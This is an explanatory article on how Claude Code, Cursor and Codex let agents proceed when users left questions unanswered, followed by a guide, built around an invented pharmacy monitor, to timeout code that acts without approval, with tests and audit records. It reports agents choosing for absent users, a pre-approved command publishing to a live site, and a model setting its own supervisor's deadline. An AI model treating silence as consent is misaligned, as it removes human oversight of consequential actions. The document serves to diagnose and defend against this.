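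None of the 30 entries in that version's release notes mentioned the timer. On 2 July, a user named Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125 on the project's public tracker. Within an hour, another user had posted an undocumented variable that controlled the timer. The issue eventually received 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

Anthropic reversed the change about two days after the report, in version 2.1.200. According to the release notes, questions "no longer auto-continue by default", but users can set a time limit. Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who had made the change, later apologised for it on the discussion site Hacker News. In the same discussion, Alders said that Claude had done the research behind the analysis and that the post labelled the findings as Claude's.

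*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a blog post from 9 July, describes Claude Code proceeding without an answer three times in one day while its user was still thinking. The user had probably not yet updated to version 2.1.200, which waits for an answer unless someone sets a time limit.

The timer ran for 60 seconds but showed a countdown only for the last 20. Until then, the question looked like one that would wait forever. A developer running several agents at once could easily miss the countdown. One user on Hacker News looked up the answer in documentation on a second screen, then turned back to find that the agent had moved on. If the user had answered only some parts of a question, the timer submitted those answers and left the model to guess the rest.

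### Why exempting permission prompts didn't protect everyone

The timer didn't apply when Claude Code asked for permission to use a tool or for approval of a plan. Anthropic's documentation for developers similarly distinguishes asking permission to delete files from asking which database a new project should use.

But that exemption helps only people who still see permission prompts. Many developers approve certain commands in advance, or switch the prompts off, so the agent can work without interruptions. Suppose a developer has pre-approved the command that publishes a website, then steps away. The agent asks whether to publish to the test site or the live one. After a minute without an answer, it picks the live site, and the pre-approved command runs without a permission prompt.

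The developer in this example approved the command expecting to choose the destination. As nocode.tech points out, the question was the only check such users had left.

One commenter on Hacker News replied that nobody should depend on such a check, because the model decides whether to ask, and that limits on an agent's power should come from outside it. This is good advice, since an agent that asks about the live site one day may not ask the next. But a developer who had known about the timer could have withdrawn the pre-approval before leaving the desk.

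### Who chose the answer

Accounts differ on what happened when the 60 seconds ran out. According to *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, Claude Code "just picks for you". Tsukuboshi (2026) explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that, under the optional setting that replaced the original timer, Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog when time runs out.

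The message to the model is the best evidence of what the 1 July version did. It told the model to use its best judgement, so the model could choose any of the options or do something else. *Claude Code AskUserQuestion Frozen*, a troubleshooting guide from Aident, a company that connects AI agents to other software, quotes a notice from that period that Claude Code had "continued without an answer". That wording would be odd if the program had just submitted the selected option.

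It is unclear whether the later setting works differently. Tsukuboshi cites Anthropic's settings page but doesn't describe a test. Alders found the original code still present in version 2.1.211, which suggests that the model still chooses. Both could be partly right, because the original timer also submitted any answers the user had already given. It would be safer to try the setting with a harmless question first, because if the model still chooses, users can't check its answer before walking away, as they could with a preselected option.

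### The case for a timer

Shihipar was responding to users' complaints that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timer liked it. Shihipar hadn't built the question tool as a safety check but acknowledged that some users had come to treat it as one. Shihipar also wrote that the timer should have been optional and in the release notes from the start.

Alders agreed about the problem, having left Claude to work for hours and returned to find that it had stopped near the beginning to ask a question. Other users on Hacker News wanted the feature too. One thought the models were good enough to choose for themselves and found it easier to correct them afterwards, especially when running many agents. Another wanted to turn the timer on for overnight sessions, as long as the agent always waited for an answer before deleting anything or changing outside systems.

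Suppose a developer starts an eight-hour job at midnight and goes to bed, and the agent asks a question ten minutes later. There is almost nothing to gain by waiting, because the developer won't reply until morning, and by then the agent will have done only ten minutes of work. But if the developer is at the desk and needs 90 seconds to think, proceeding after a minute saves only 30 seconds and may send the agent in the wrong direction.

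A longer limit would have suited both developers better. Raising it from one minute to ten would delay the sleeping developer's work by nine more minutes, about 2% of the night, and give the other developer ten times as long to answer. But if the agent asked 20 questions during the night, the waits would add up to three hours and 20 minutes, compared with 20 minutes under the original timer.

Anthropic couldn't tell from its internal trial how often each situation occurs among its customers. One commenter suggested that people outside the company are less equipped to leave Claude Code running unsupervised. Anthropic's staff could also ask the person who built the timer what it did.

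Some commenters assumed that a company as large as Anthropic must have made the decision collectively. Shihipar replied, "I did make the decision, and shipped the PR", meaning the code change. So one engineer at Anthropic chose the default for other people's projects, though those people would face most of the consequences of a wrong guess. Now each user has to choose to turn the timer on. According to Tsukuboshi, Claude Code reads this option only from a user's personal settings, so nobody can turn it on for a whole team by editing a shared project file.

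### Questions that Cursor marked as skipped

Cursor's users had been complaining about question timeouts since at least February. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user reported that an agent had started writing code when its planning questions went unanswered. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and could only suggest answering before the time ran out.

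In April, a user left eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours to measure how long each took to close (Baillie, 2026, *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*). All eight closed by themselves, the quickest after 18 minutes and the slowest after three hours and 17 minutes. Two sets of the same size and type closed after 18 minutes and after two hours and 20 minutes. On an earlier night, a set had closed after 44 seconds.

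Each time, the model received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". It would have received the same message if Baillie had pressed the skip button, so it could not distinguish a deliberate skip from silence.

Cursor's staff traced the varying delays, such as 18 minutes and three hours, to a programming fault rather than a deliberate time limit. The editor needed an open connection while it waited for an answer. When the connection dropped after a long idle period, the software treated the missing answer as an empty one and reported it as a skip.

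But Cursor seems to have chosen to let agents continue. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member defended the timeout as the best default for most users, but accepted that it might not suit everyone. One user there found it useful when leaving an agent to work alone, but wanted to be able to turn it off. In another thread, staff described the automatic skip as a behaviour they had since removed. There may therefore have been a deliberate timer as well as the fault.

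The timeouts also caused users to lose answers. Agents sometimes asked up to ten questions at once, some of which needed research. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took about half a minute per decision. At that rate, ten questions would take about five minutes even without research. Baillie was still typing when one set of questions closed, and the answers never reached the agent.

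According to a June report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, the question panel stayed open after the timeout and still accepted answers, but the model ignored them. New messages waited in a queue until the user pressed Stop. Cursor's staff replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user tested this by leaving one panel untouched, typing part of an answer in a second, and selecting an option without submitting it in a third. All three timed out, although the panel with the half-typed answer lasted longer.

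The time limit could bother even users who answered before it ran out. The user who posted *askTool timeout should be disableable* felt anxious and rushed when reading the agent's explanations, because the questions might disappear at any moment.

By late June, Cursor's staff were calling it a bug when the agent continued while a question was open. They told skizadi_yahoo in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions* that a fix was coming. The new software keeps the connection alive while a question is open. If the connection still drops, the question stays open after the editor reconnects.

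Cursor staff later told Baillie that agents had waited for answers since version 3.10, and asked for a reply only if the problem persisted. No reply followed in the thread, which is weak evidence that the fix works. Users had also asked for separate messages for a timeout and a skip. Cursor decided not to add them because it had removed the known way a question could be skipped without the user. If another fault produces an empty answer, Cursor may again tell the model that the user chose to skip.

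### Codex questions with an expiry time

In Codex, the model can set the time limit itself. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions*, explains that a question can carry an optional number of milliseconds, after which the program displaying it may answer on the user's behalf. In Plan mode, where Codex works out what to do before doing it, users saw a 60-second countdown, and Codex selected an answer when it ended. (Mercer is a pen name used by Aident's staff, who base the explanation on OpenAI's documentation.)

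This arrangement lets the agent decide how long its own supervisor has to respond, which El Bruno's share-buying sample prevents.

As of 31 July, Codex had no setting to turn the timer off, and a request for one was still open on OpenAI's issue tracker. One commenter on Hacker News said OpenAI was refusing to add one, though an open request doesn't prove that. The commenter added that some customers had made their own versions with an off switch, because much of Codex's code is public.

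Other users gave Codex a standing instruction never to put a time limit on a question. Mercer reports that this worked for only some users, because the model can fail to follow an instruction. So the guide adds a small script that deletes the time limit from each question before the user sees it.

Without any time limits, an unattended job may stop until morning. Mercer suggests authorising Codex beforehand to choose the narrowest option when it is only reading or researching, but making it wait for an answer before it writes files, sends messages, or buys or deletes anything.

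According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, Codex can also use the same kind of question to ask for approval when an action in a connected app would have side effects, with options such as "Accept" and "Decline". A timer that chose "Accept" would be far more dangerous than one that chose a design. Mercer treats approvals as a separate process, and none of the complaints described here involves a timer answering an approval request.

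In September, OpenAI was testing a design that makes the timer less necessary. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes test versions in which a question stays open while the agent continues with other work. Users can move between questions without losing half-written answers. A new question still shows a countdown, which disappears as soon as the user opens the question or starts typing.

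This would let the sleeping developer's agent continue any work that didn't depend on the answer, but the agent could waste work if it misjudged what did. Suppose the agent asks whether an old function name must keep working, then spends the night rewriting files that use the function. If the developer answers yes in the morning, much of that work may have to be redone.

### What users lost

The documented losses are mostly time, typed answers and trust. Claude Code did work its users hadn't chosen, and a Cursor agent wrote code when its user wanted a plan. Another Cursor user, replying to Baillie, came back to a sleeping computer and found that the agent had finished changing files while its questions were still on the screen. In *Questionnaire timeout falsely treated as “skipped”*, a user noticed the false skip and intervened before the agent went further.

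None of these accounts traces a deleted database, a lost project or a faulty release to a question timer. One commenter on Hacker News warned that Claude Code might overwrite work that a developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history, but didn't report that it had. Another had deleted the wrong project by hand and rebuilt the lost work from the agent's conversation logs, so some such losses would be recoverable.

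nocode.tech mentions deleted files and damaged databases in its article about the timer, but attributes them to a fault involving a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other unwanted answers had other causes. Anthropic had added mouse support to Claude Code's menus, including permission prompts, and some users found that clicking on the window to bring it to the front selected an option.

The lack of a documented disaster is only modest evidence that the timers were harmless. Claude Code's timer ran for all users for only about three days, which left little time for a rare accident. Cursor's problem lasted for months, but anyone investigating a loss would have found a message that the user had skipped the question, and might have stopped looking. The number of complaints doesn't measure the harm either, since 384 thumbs-up reactions show how many people objected to a timer but not how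 many it affected.

### How the assistants behave now

The table gives the latest documented behaviour of each product.

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| When unanswered questions closed | After 60 seconds | After 44 seconds to more than three hours, in one user's records | After a time set in the question, 60 seconds in Plan mode |
| What the model received | A message that the user might be away | A message that the user had skipped the questions | A selected answer |
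| Warning | A countdown for the last 20 seconds | None that users could rely on | A countdown |
| How users could stop it at the time | An undocumented variable | No setting | An instruction or a script |
| Latest documented behaviour | Waits unless the user sets a limit | Waits, according to staff, since version 3.10 | In test versions from September, keeps working while the question stays open |

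Anthropic has since blocked another way to produce a timed answer. Other programs can run Claude Code and pass it the user's replies. According to Anthropic's November 2026 changelog, Claude Code now rejects any of these replies that contain an undocumented field for the away-from-keyboard timer. In some cloud sessions, Anthropic has also stopped add-on scripts from replacing the user's answer to a question.

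The same changelog introduces a setting that makes Claude Code refuse any action that would otherwise wait for permission, then continue with the rest of the task. A developer can therefore leave a job running overnight without letting it stall on a permission prompt or letting silence count as approval. The setting doesn't cover questions such as which design to use, so the developer still has to decide beforehand whether the agent should wait for an answer or guess.

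## How timeout code proceeds by accident, and how to test for it

A programming fault closed some of Cursor's questions. A similar fault in a program that asks for permission can make it spend money, publish files or delete records without that permission.

In the invented pharmacy, the monitor handles a courier request in seven steps. It creates the request, delivers it, waits, registers that the time limit has passed, decides what to do, acts, and records the result. Suppose the chief pharmacist has signed the courier policy, but tonight neither pharmacist answers and the other site never confirms that it has room. The policy then doesn't apply, so the monitor should hold.

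Destruction requests run through the same code, so a fault that sends an unneeded van could also destroy good medicine.

### Settings that nobody chose

A new request needs a time limit and a default. If the developer doesn't set them, they come from somewhere else.

```
settings = hospital_settings          # on_timeout = "proceed"
settings.add(destruction_settings)    # no entry for on_timeout
create_request("Destroy stock?", settings)
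```

Here, somebody had made "proceed" the default with harmless requests in mind, such as emailing a weekly report. The developer who later added the destruction request wrote nothing about timeouts, so that request inherited "proceed". The program should not start if any request lacks its own timeout entry.

A missing time limit can cause the same trouble. The documentation for bunqueue, a workflow tool, warns against code that substitutes zero when the settings contain no limit. Zero means no limit for an ordinary step, but when the tool is waiting for an answer, it means the deadline has already passed. If the monitor proceeded on timeout, that code would send a van as soon as the alarm went off.

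Microsoft's *Chapter 5*, part of a tutorial on controlling AI agents, contains a sample policy file with a rule for transferring money. The program sends a transfer to a person for approval only if the rule includes the phrase "requires human approval". Microsoft points out that if somebody accidentally deletes the phrase, the program will block every transfer without sending it to anyone. Deleting the whole rule would be worse, because the sample allows any action that no rule covers.

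An upgrade can also change a default. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of computers, can have another program check each proposed change before accepting it. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the old default was to accept the change if the check failed to respond. The newer default is to reject it, and the default time limit dropped from 30 seconds to 10. This is more cautious, but a check that takes 15 seconds, which the old time limit allowed, would time out every time after the upgrade.

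### Requests that reach nobody, or a machine

Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's tool for building and releasing software, has a step that pauses until a person has checked something. Microsoft's *ManualValidation@1* lists two options for when nobody responds: "reject" (the default) and "resume". The example on the page emails two addresses, waits a day and then resumes if nobody has responded.

The list of people to notify can also be empty, which Microsoft suggests for test runs. If a developer copied the example and forgot to restore the addresses after testing, the release process would notify nobody, wait a day and continue.

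A machine can also trigger an approval by mistake. n8n, a tool for connecting online services, can pause a workflow until something opens a web link. n8n's *Wait* describes an option to ignore bots such as link previewers. Without it, a chat app that opens the pharmacist's approval link to generate a preview could resume the workflow while the pharmacist sleeps. A link that opens a page with YES and NO buttons would be safer.

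An answer may also reach the wrong request. Cloudflare's workflow software matches answers to waiting steps by a label such as "approval". *Events and parameters*, in Cloudflare's documentation, explains that the software stores an early answer until a step with that label starts waiting. If one workflow handled the courier and then the destruction under the same label, a pharmacist who tapped YES twice for the courier might also approve the destruction.

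Temporal's sample agent ignores any answer that doesn't carry the current request's identifier. *Workflow steps and waits* recommends three further checks: that the person answering is allowed to approve this request, that the workflow is still waiting, and that it hasn't already used the approval.

### Waits that end without a yes

The simplest fault is to check for the wrong answer.

```
answer = wait_for_answer(limit = 65 minutes)
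if answer != "no":
    send_courier()
```

A missing answer isn't "no", so the van leaves. The code should act only if the answer is "yes".

Checking that an answer exists isn't enough either. When Upstash's wait function times out, it returns an object with a field marking the timeout. JavaScript treats any object as true, so `if (answer)` would pass. In Temporal's *Approval Pattern*, several samples have a variable called "approved" that becomes true when any reply arrives, including a refusal. The samples then check the actual decision, but a developer who wrote "if approved, send the courier" would send the courier even after a refusal.

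The printed excerpts from Temporal's sample agent contain a subtler mistake. They use the name `approval_decision` both for the function that receives answers and for the variable that stores one. The code waits until that name has a value, but it already refers to the function, so the wait would end before anybody replied. What the agent did next would depend on the code after the wait. The full program may be different, since Temporal describes it as timing out after five minutes, but anyone who copied the excerpts would have the same bug.

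Other code never looks at the answer.

```
wait_for_answer(limit = 65 minutes)
send_courier()
```

In n8n, this would send the van, because the workflow resumes at the next step when the wait limit passes. In Temporal, the result depends on the programming language. The Python version raises an error, which normally stops the code. The Java, TypeScript and Go versions return "false" and the code continues to the next line, so Python code translated line by line into Java would no longer stop at the timeout.

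Cloudflare's wait also raises an error when it times out. An example in Cloudflare's introduction to the software publishes an image right after the approval step, and only that error keeps an unapproved image offline. If a developer adds code that catches the error and ignores it, the image is published without approval.

```
try:
    wait_for_answer(limit = 65 minutes)
catch error:
    log("No answer")
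send_courier()
```

Cloudflare recommends this structure for workflows that should continue without an answer, and its sample logs "No approval received, proceeding with default action". A developer who added the same structure to the image example to get rid of an error would publish images that nobody had approved.

Documentation can also leave the behaviour unclear. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes one sample that checks for a missing answer after the approval function times out, and another, for processing expense claims, that doesn't. If the function returns without an answer, the second sample will process a claim that nobody approved. If the function raises an error instead, as Cloudflare's basic wait does, the claim won't be processed. A developer should test which of these happens before relying on either sample.

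### Time limits that pass early, late or never

The invented alarm goes off at 01:10, and the request should expire at 02:15. Whether it does depends on whose clock the program reads.

```
limit = "02:15"                   # hospital time
if server_clock() >= limit:       # server time
    expire(request)
```

n8n always uses the server's time, whatever time zone the workflow is set to. If the server were on Paris time, an hour ahead of the hospital, the request would expire at 01:15, five minutes after the alarm. If the server were an hour behind, it would expire at 03:15, five minutes after the medicine had spoiled.

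Temporal's *Updatable / Debounced Timer Pattern* recommends storing the deadline as an absolute time, which doesn't change with the time zone. It also advises checking that any new deadline is in the future, because a deadline in the past expires immediately.

A request for more time can also fail. In that guide's basic Java sample, the code that extends the deadline adjusts a timer that the program isn't waiting on, so the original deadline still applies. The sample rejects requests that time out, but if it proceeded instead, a pharmacist could press WAIT and the van would still leave at the original time.

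Some time limits take effect far too late. Agno has no background timer, although its *Confirmation Timeout Example* says the timeout action "fires automatically". If nothing resumed the workflow until a pharmacist opened the app at 07:00, Agno would apply the default almost four hours after the stock had spoiled. The hospital would need a scheduled task to resume the workflow at 02:15.

A shorter limit elsewhere can also end the wait. In Azure Pipelines, the job that contains the pause stops after 60 minutes unless the developer changes its limit, so a 65-minute pause would never finish. AWS warns that its service for running agents will end a program's session after 15 minutes if the program stops responding to health checks while it waits.

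Sometimes the timer itself is broken. A bug report on Red Hat's issue tracker describes an approval step that was still pending after its one-minute limit. In *Bug in the Wait node*, an n8n user reports that the wait limit works in minutes but not in seconds. Both bugs may be fixed by now, but if the hospital discovered a similar one during a real alarm, it would lose its stock.

### Safety checks that don't respond

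At minute 65, the monitor has to find out whether the other site has room.

```
objection = ask_other_site("Any reason not to send it?", limit = 10 seconds)
if not objection:
    send_courier()
```

If the other site's computer is down, it sends no objection, so the van leaves for a site that may be full. The monitor should ask the site to confirm that it has room, and treat anything other than a confirmation as an unmet condition.

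Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls the two possible responses to a missing check "Fail", which rejects the change, and "Ignore", which accepts it. Elastic's *Network policies*, written for an older version of its software, explains that under "Ignore", if Kubernetes can't reach the check, a command succeeds after about 30 seconds, and the delay is the only sign that the command wasn't checked.

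Operators may not see the problem in their statistics either. Kubernetes counts the changes its checks reject, including those rejected because a check didn't respond. That count leaves out changes that go through under "Ignore", so a dashboard built on it could show the fewest rejections, and look healthiest, when the checks are down.

Ignoring a missing response is sometimes sensible. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends it for programs that adjust a proposed change, for example by filling in a missing setting, as long as another check examines the final version. Blocking is risky when two checks must each approve the other's restart, because if both go down, neither can start again.

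The courier has no later check that would catch a full site, so the monitor should hold and keep calling, as the policy requires.

The table compares what the workflow tools do when nobody responds. AWS's Step Functions lets the developer choose the path after a timeout.

| Tool | When nobody responds in time | How it could proceed by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Agno | Cancels the workflow by default, but can approve or skip the step | A copied sample contains "approve" |
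| AWS Step Functions | Follows the path the developer chose, which AWS advises should usually block the action | The path leads to the action |
| Temporal | Raises an error in Python and returns "false" in Java, TypeScript and Go | The code ignores the "false" |
| Cloudflare | Raises an error, and the workflow fails | The code catches the error and continues |
| Microsoft Azure Pipelines | Rejects by default, but can resume | A copied example contains "resume" |
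| n8n | Resumes at the next step | The next step acts without checking for an answer |
| Kubernetes | Rejects the change by default, but can accept it | Somebody chose "Ignore" for a check that matters |

Agno's "skip" can be a good choice for an irreversible step. Its example pauses before deleting old records, and if nobody answers within ten seconds, it skips the deletion and writes a report. A later step written as if the deletion had happened would still be wrong.

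### Second vans and late refusals

Suppose the other site has confirmed that it has room, so the policy allows the monitor to send a van. The monitor can still send too many vans.

```
repeat up to 3 times:
    reply = courier.book("refrigerator 2")
    if reply arrived:
        stop
```

If the courier firm accepts the booking but its reply gets lost, the monitor books again. Three lost replies would bring three vans and cost £1,800.

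To prevent this, the monitor can create a unique identifier for the booking before the first attempt, such as "fridge2-0110-courier", and send it with every attempt. The firm then recognises a repeat and returns the original booking. If the firm's system can't do that, the monitor should check whether a booking exists before it tries again.

Workflow tools often retry automatically, so a developer may not know that a step can run twice. Cloudflare warns that some functions "may repeat on retry" and should carry only lightweight updates, so a booking doesn't belong in one.

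A refusal may arrive while the monitor is getting ready to act.

```
02:15:00   monitor checks for an answer and finds none
02:15:04   pharmacist's NO arrives
02:15:10   monitor books the courier
```

With the invented reply times, about one in 180 people who hadn't yet replied would do so during those ten seconds. A visible countdown could lead more people to reply in the last few seconds.

The monitor should therefore check again immediately before it books. *Signal or Timeout* describes a similar check in an online shop, which looks up whether a customer has paid before cancelling the order for non-payment.

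Even with a second check, a refusal can arrive just before the action starts and be missed, unless the database checks for a refusal and marks the action as started in a single operation. If the NO comes first, the monitor can't start the action. If the action comes first, the NO is too late to prevent the booking, and the monitor should treat it as an instruction to turn the van round. It should also tell the pharmacist that the van has left, because "Refusal received" would suggest that it hadn't.

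### Records of answers that nobody gave

Many programs have nowhere to record that a request went unanswered. The audit table in Cloudflare's sample accepts only "approved" or "rejected" and requires the name of whoever decided. A developer who made the program proceed on timeout would have to leave the action out of the table, change the table, or record an approval that nobody gave.

One of Temporal's guides records an unanswered request as "TIMEOUT", and the other records it as "REJECTED". With the second, a manager who counted refusals couldn't tell whether reviewers disliked the agent's proposals or never saw them. AgentField's *Approval Methods* has a separate status, "expired", and its sample code raises an error when it finds that status.

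Late answers can corrupt the record too. bunqueue used to accept answers to workflows that had already finished, so a dashboard could show an approval that had no effect. It now rejects them. The hospital should keep late answers but store them separately, with the time they arrived.

The monitor needs at least these states for each request:

| State | Meaning | What the monitor may do |
|---|---|---|
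| Waiting | Nobody has answered, and the time limit hasn't passed | Keep trying to reach a pharmacist |
| Approved | A named pharmacist said yes | Take the action once |
| Refused | A named pharmacist said no | Nothing |
| Expired | The time limit passed without a valid answer | Hold, unless a named policy allows the action |
| Cancelled | The monitor or a person withdrew the request, for example because the refrigerator recovered | Nothing |

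A separate field should record whether the van has left. If the van leaves at 02:15 and the pharmacist refuses at 02:16, the hospital needs to know both.

### A safer timeout handler

This version holds unless it can find a reason to act.

```
when the time limit passes:
    change the state from "waiting" to "expired"
    if the state was no longer "waiting":
        stop                              # somebody answered first

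    policy = find_policy(request.action)
    if there is no policy, or any condition is unmet or unknown:
        log("expired, holding")
        keep calling and accept late answers
        stop

    in a single database operation:
        if the state is still "expired" and action_id is unused:
            mark action_id as used
        otherwise:
            stop

    log("nobody approved, acting under policy", policy.number)
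    book_courier(action_id)
    tell both pharmacists that nobody approved the van
```

The program never acts on "expired" alone. For the destruction request, it finds no policy and holds, even if a developer has given the request a time limit by mistake. It treats an unknown condition as unmet, so it doesn't release the van when the computer at the other site fails to respond.

A held request can still change from "expired" to "approved". If the pharmacist says yes at minute 70, the monitor should check that the alarm is still active and then book the van with the same identifier, so that a late yes and a timeout can't each produce a booking.

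The monitor writes the log entry before it books, because if it booked first, a crash between the two steps would leave a van on the road with no record of why. If the monitor restarts and finds an identifier marked as used but without a booking reference, it must ask the firm what happened.

### Tests to run before launch and after every upgrade

The hospital can replace the courier firm with a dummy program that counts bookings. In the table, the alarm is active and the other site has room unless the test changes that. For the destruction request, the expected result of every test is that the stock stays locked away.

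| Test | What the tester does | Expected result for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | Leaves both pharmacists' phones alone | The request expires at minute 65, one van leaves, and the log names the policy |
| No reply, and no word from the other site | Disconnects the other site as well | No van leaves, and the monitor keeps calling |
| Reply one second late | Sends NO one second after the time limit, once before the booking and once after it | No van leaves in the first case, and in the second the monitor turns it round |
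| Notification service down | Switches off the messaging system | The monitor logs the failure, still calls the landline at minute 30 and follows the policy at minute 65 |
| Restart during the wait | Restarts the server at minute 20 | The request still expires at minute 65, and one van leaves |
| Half-completed answer | Types "N" and doesn't send it | The monitor doesn't submit the draft or count it as an answer, and the draft stays on the screen |
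| Changed clock | Moves the server's clock forward an hour at minute 10, then repeats the test with a different time zone | The request doesn't expire early, and the monitor reports the change |
| Lost confirmation | Makes the dummy firm accept a booking but send no reply | The firm has one booking, however often the monitor tries |
| Software upgrade | Upgrades while a request is open, then repeats every other test | The open request keeps its time limit and default, and the other results don't change |

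A tester running the late-refusal test is unlikely to hit the right moment by chance, but a temporary one-minute pause just before the booking makes it easy.

At least the no-reply and restart tests should run with the full 65-minute limit, because a wait shortened to a few seconds may run through different code. n8n keeps waits of less than 65 seconds in the running program and saves longer ones to its database, so a restart might lose a 30-second test request but not a real one. The reported fault with limits in seconds would also mislead a tester who shortened the wait.

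Restarts also lose requests that exist only in memory. Microsoft uses an in-memory queue in its tutorial but recommends more permanent storage, such as a database, for real use.

Before an upgrade, the hospital should print every setting the monitor uses, including those it inherits, then print them again afterwards and compare the two lists. Reading the settings file isn't enough, because an upgrade can change a default that the file doesn't mention.

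### What an auditor should find

AWS advises operators to log the requested action, who reviewed it, when the system notified them, when they responded, what they decided and any escalation. Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* adds reminders and expired timers to that list. When nobody answers, the fields for the reviewer and the response time should stay blank.

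For a van that the monitor sent under the invented policy, the log might contain:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 01:10 | Request created, with the action's identifier, a time limit of 02:15, and the policy's number and version |
| 01:10 | Message sent to the first pharmacist, delivery confirmed |
| 01:40 | Landline call to the second pharmacist, no answer |
| 02:15 | Request expired with no answer |
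| 02:15 | Alarm still active, and the other site confirmed room at 02:14 |
| 02:15 | Nobody approved this action. Acting under the courier policy |
| 02:15 | Van booked, with the firm's booking reference |
| 02:16 | Both pharmacists told that the van left without an answer |
| 06:50 | First pharmacist replied YES, too late to affect the action |

An auditor should be able to trace every action to either a named person's approval or a policy in force at the time. Any action without one of these is a fault, even if it turned out well.

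The auditor should also check how long each approval took to arrive. People answer at irregular times, so if dozens of approvals came exactly 65 minutes after their requests, a timer probably produced them. Approvals that came within a second of the request's delivery may be from a link previewer.

A log won't show an action that the program failed to record, so the auditor should compare it with the courier firm's invoices and, for destroyed stock, the waste contractor's collection records. If the firm billed the hospital for nine vans and the log shows seven, the auditor should first check whether the other two went out after a retry.
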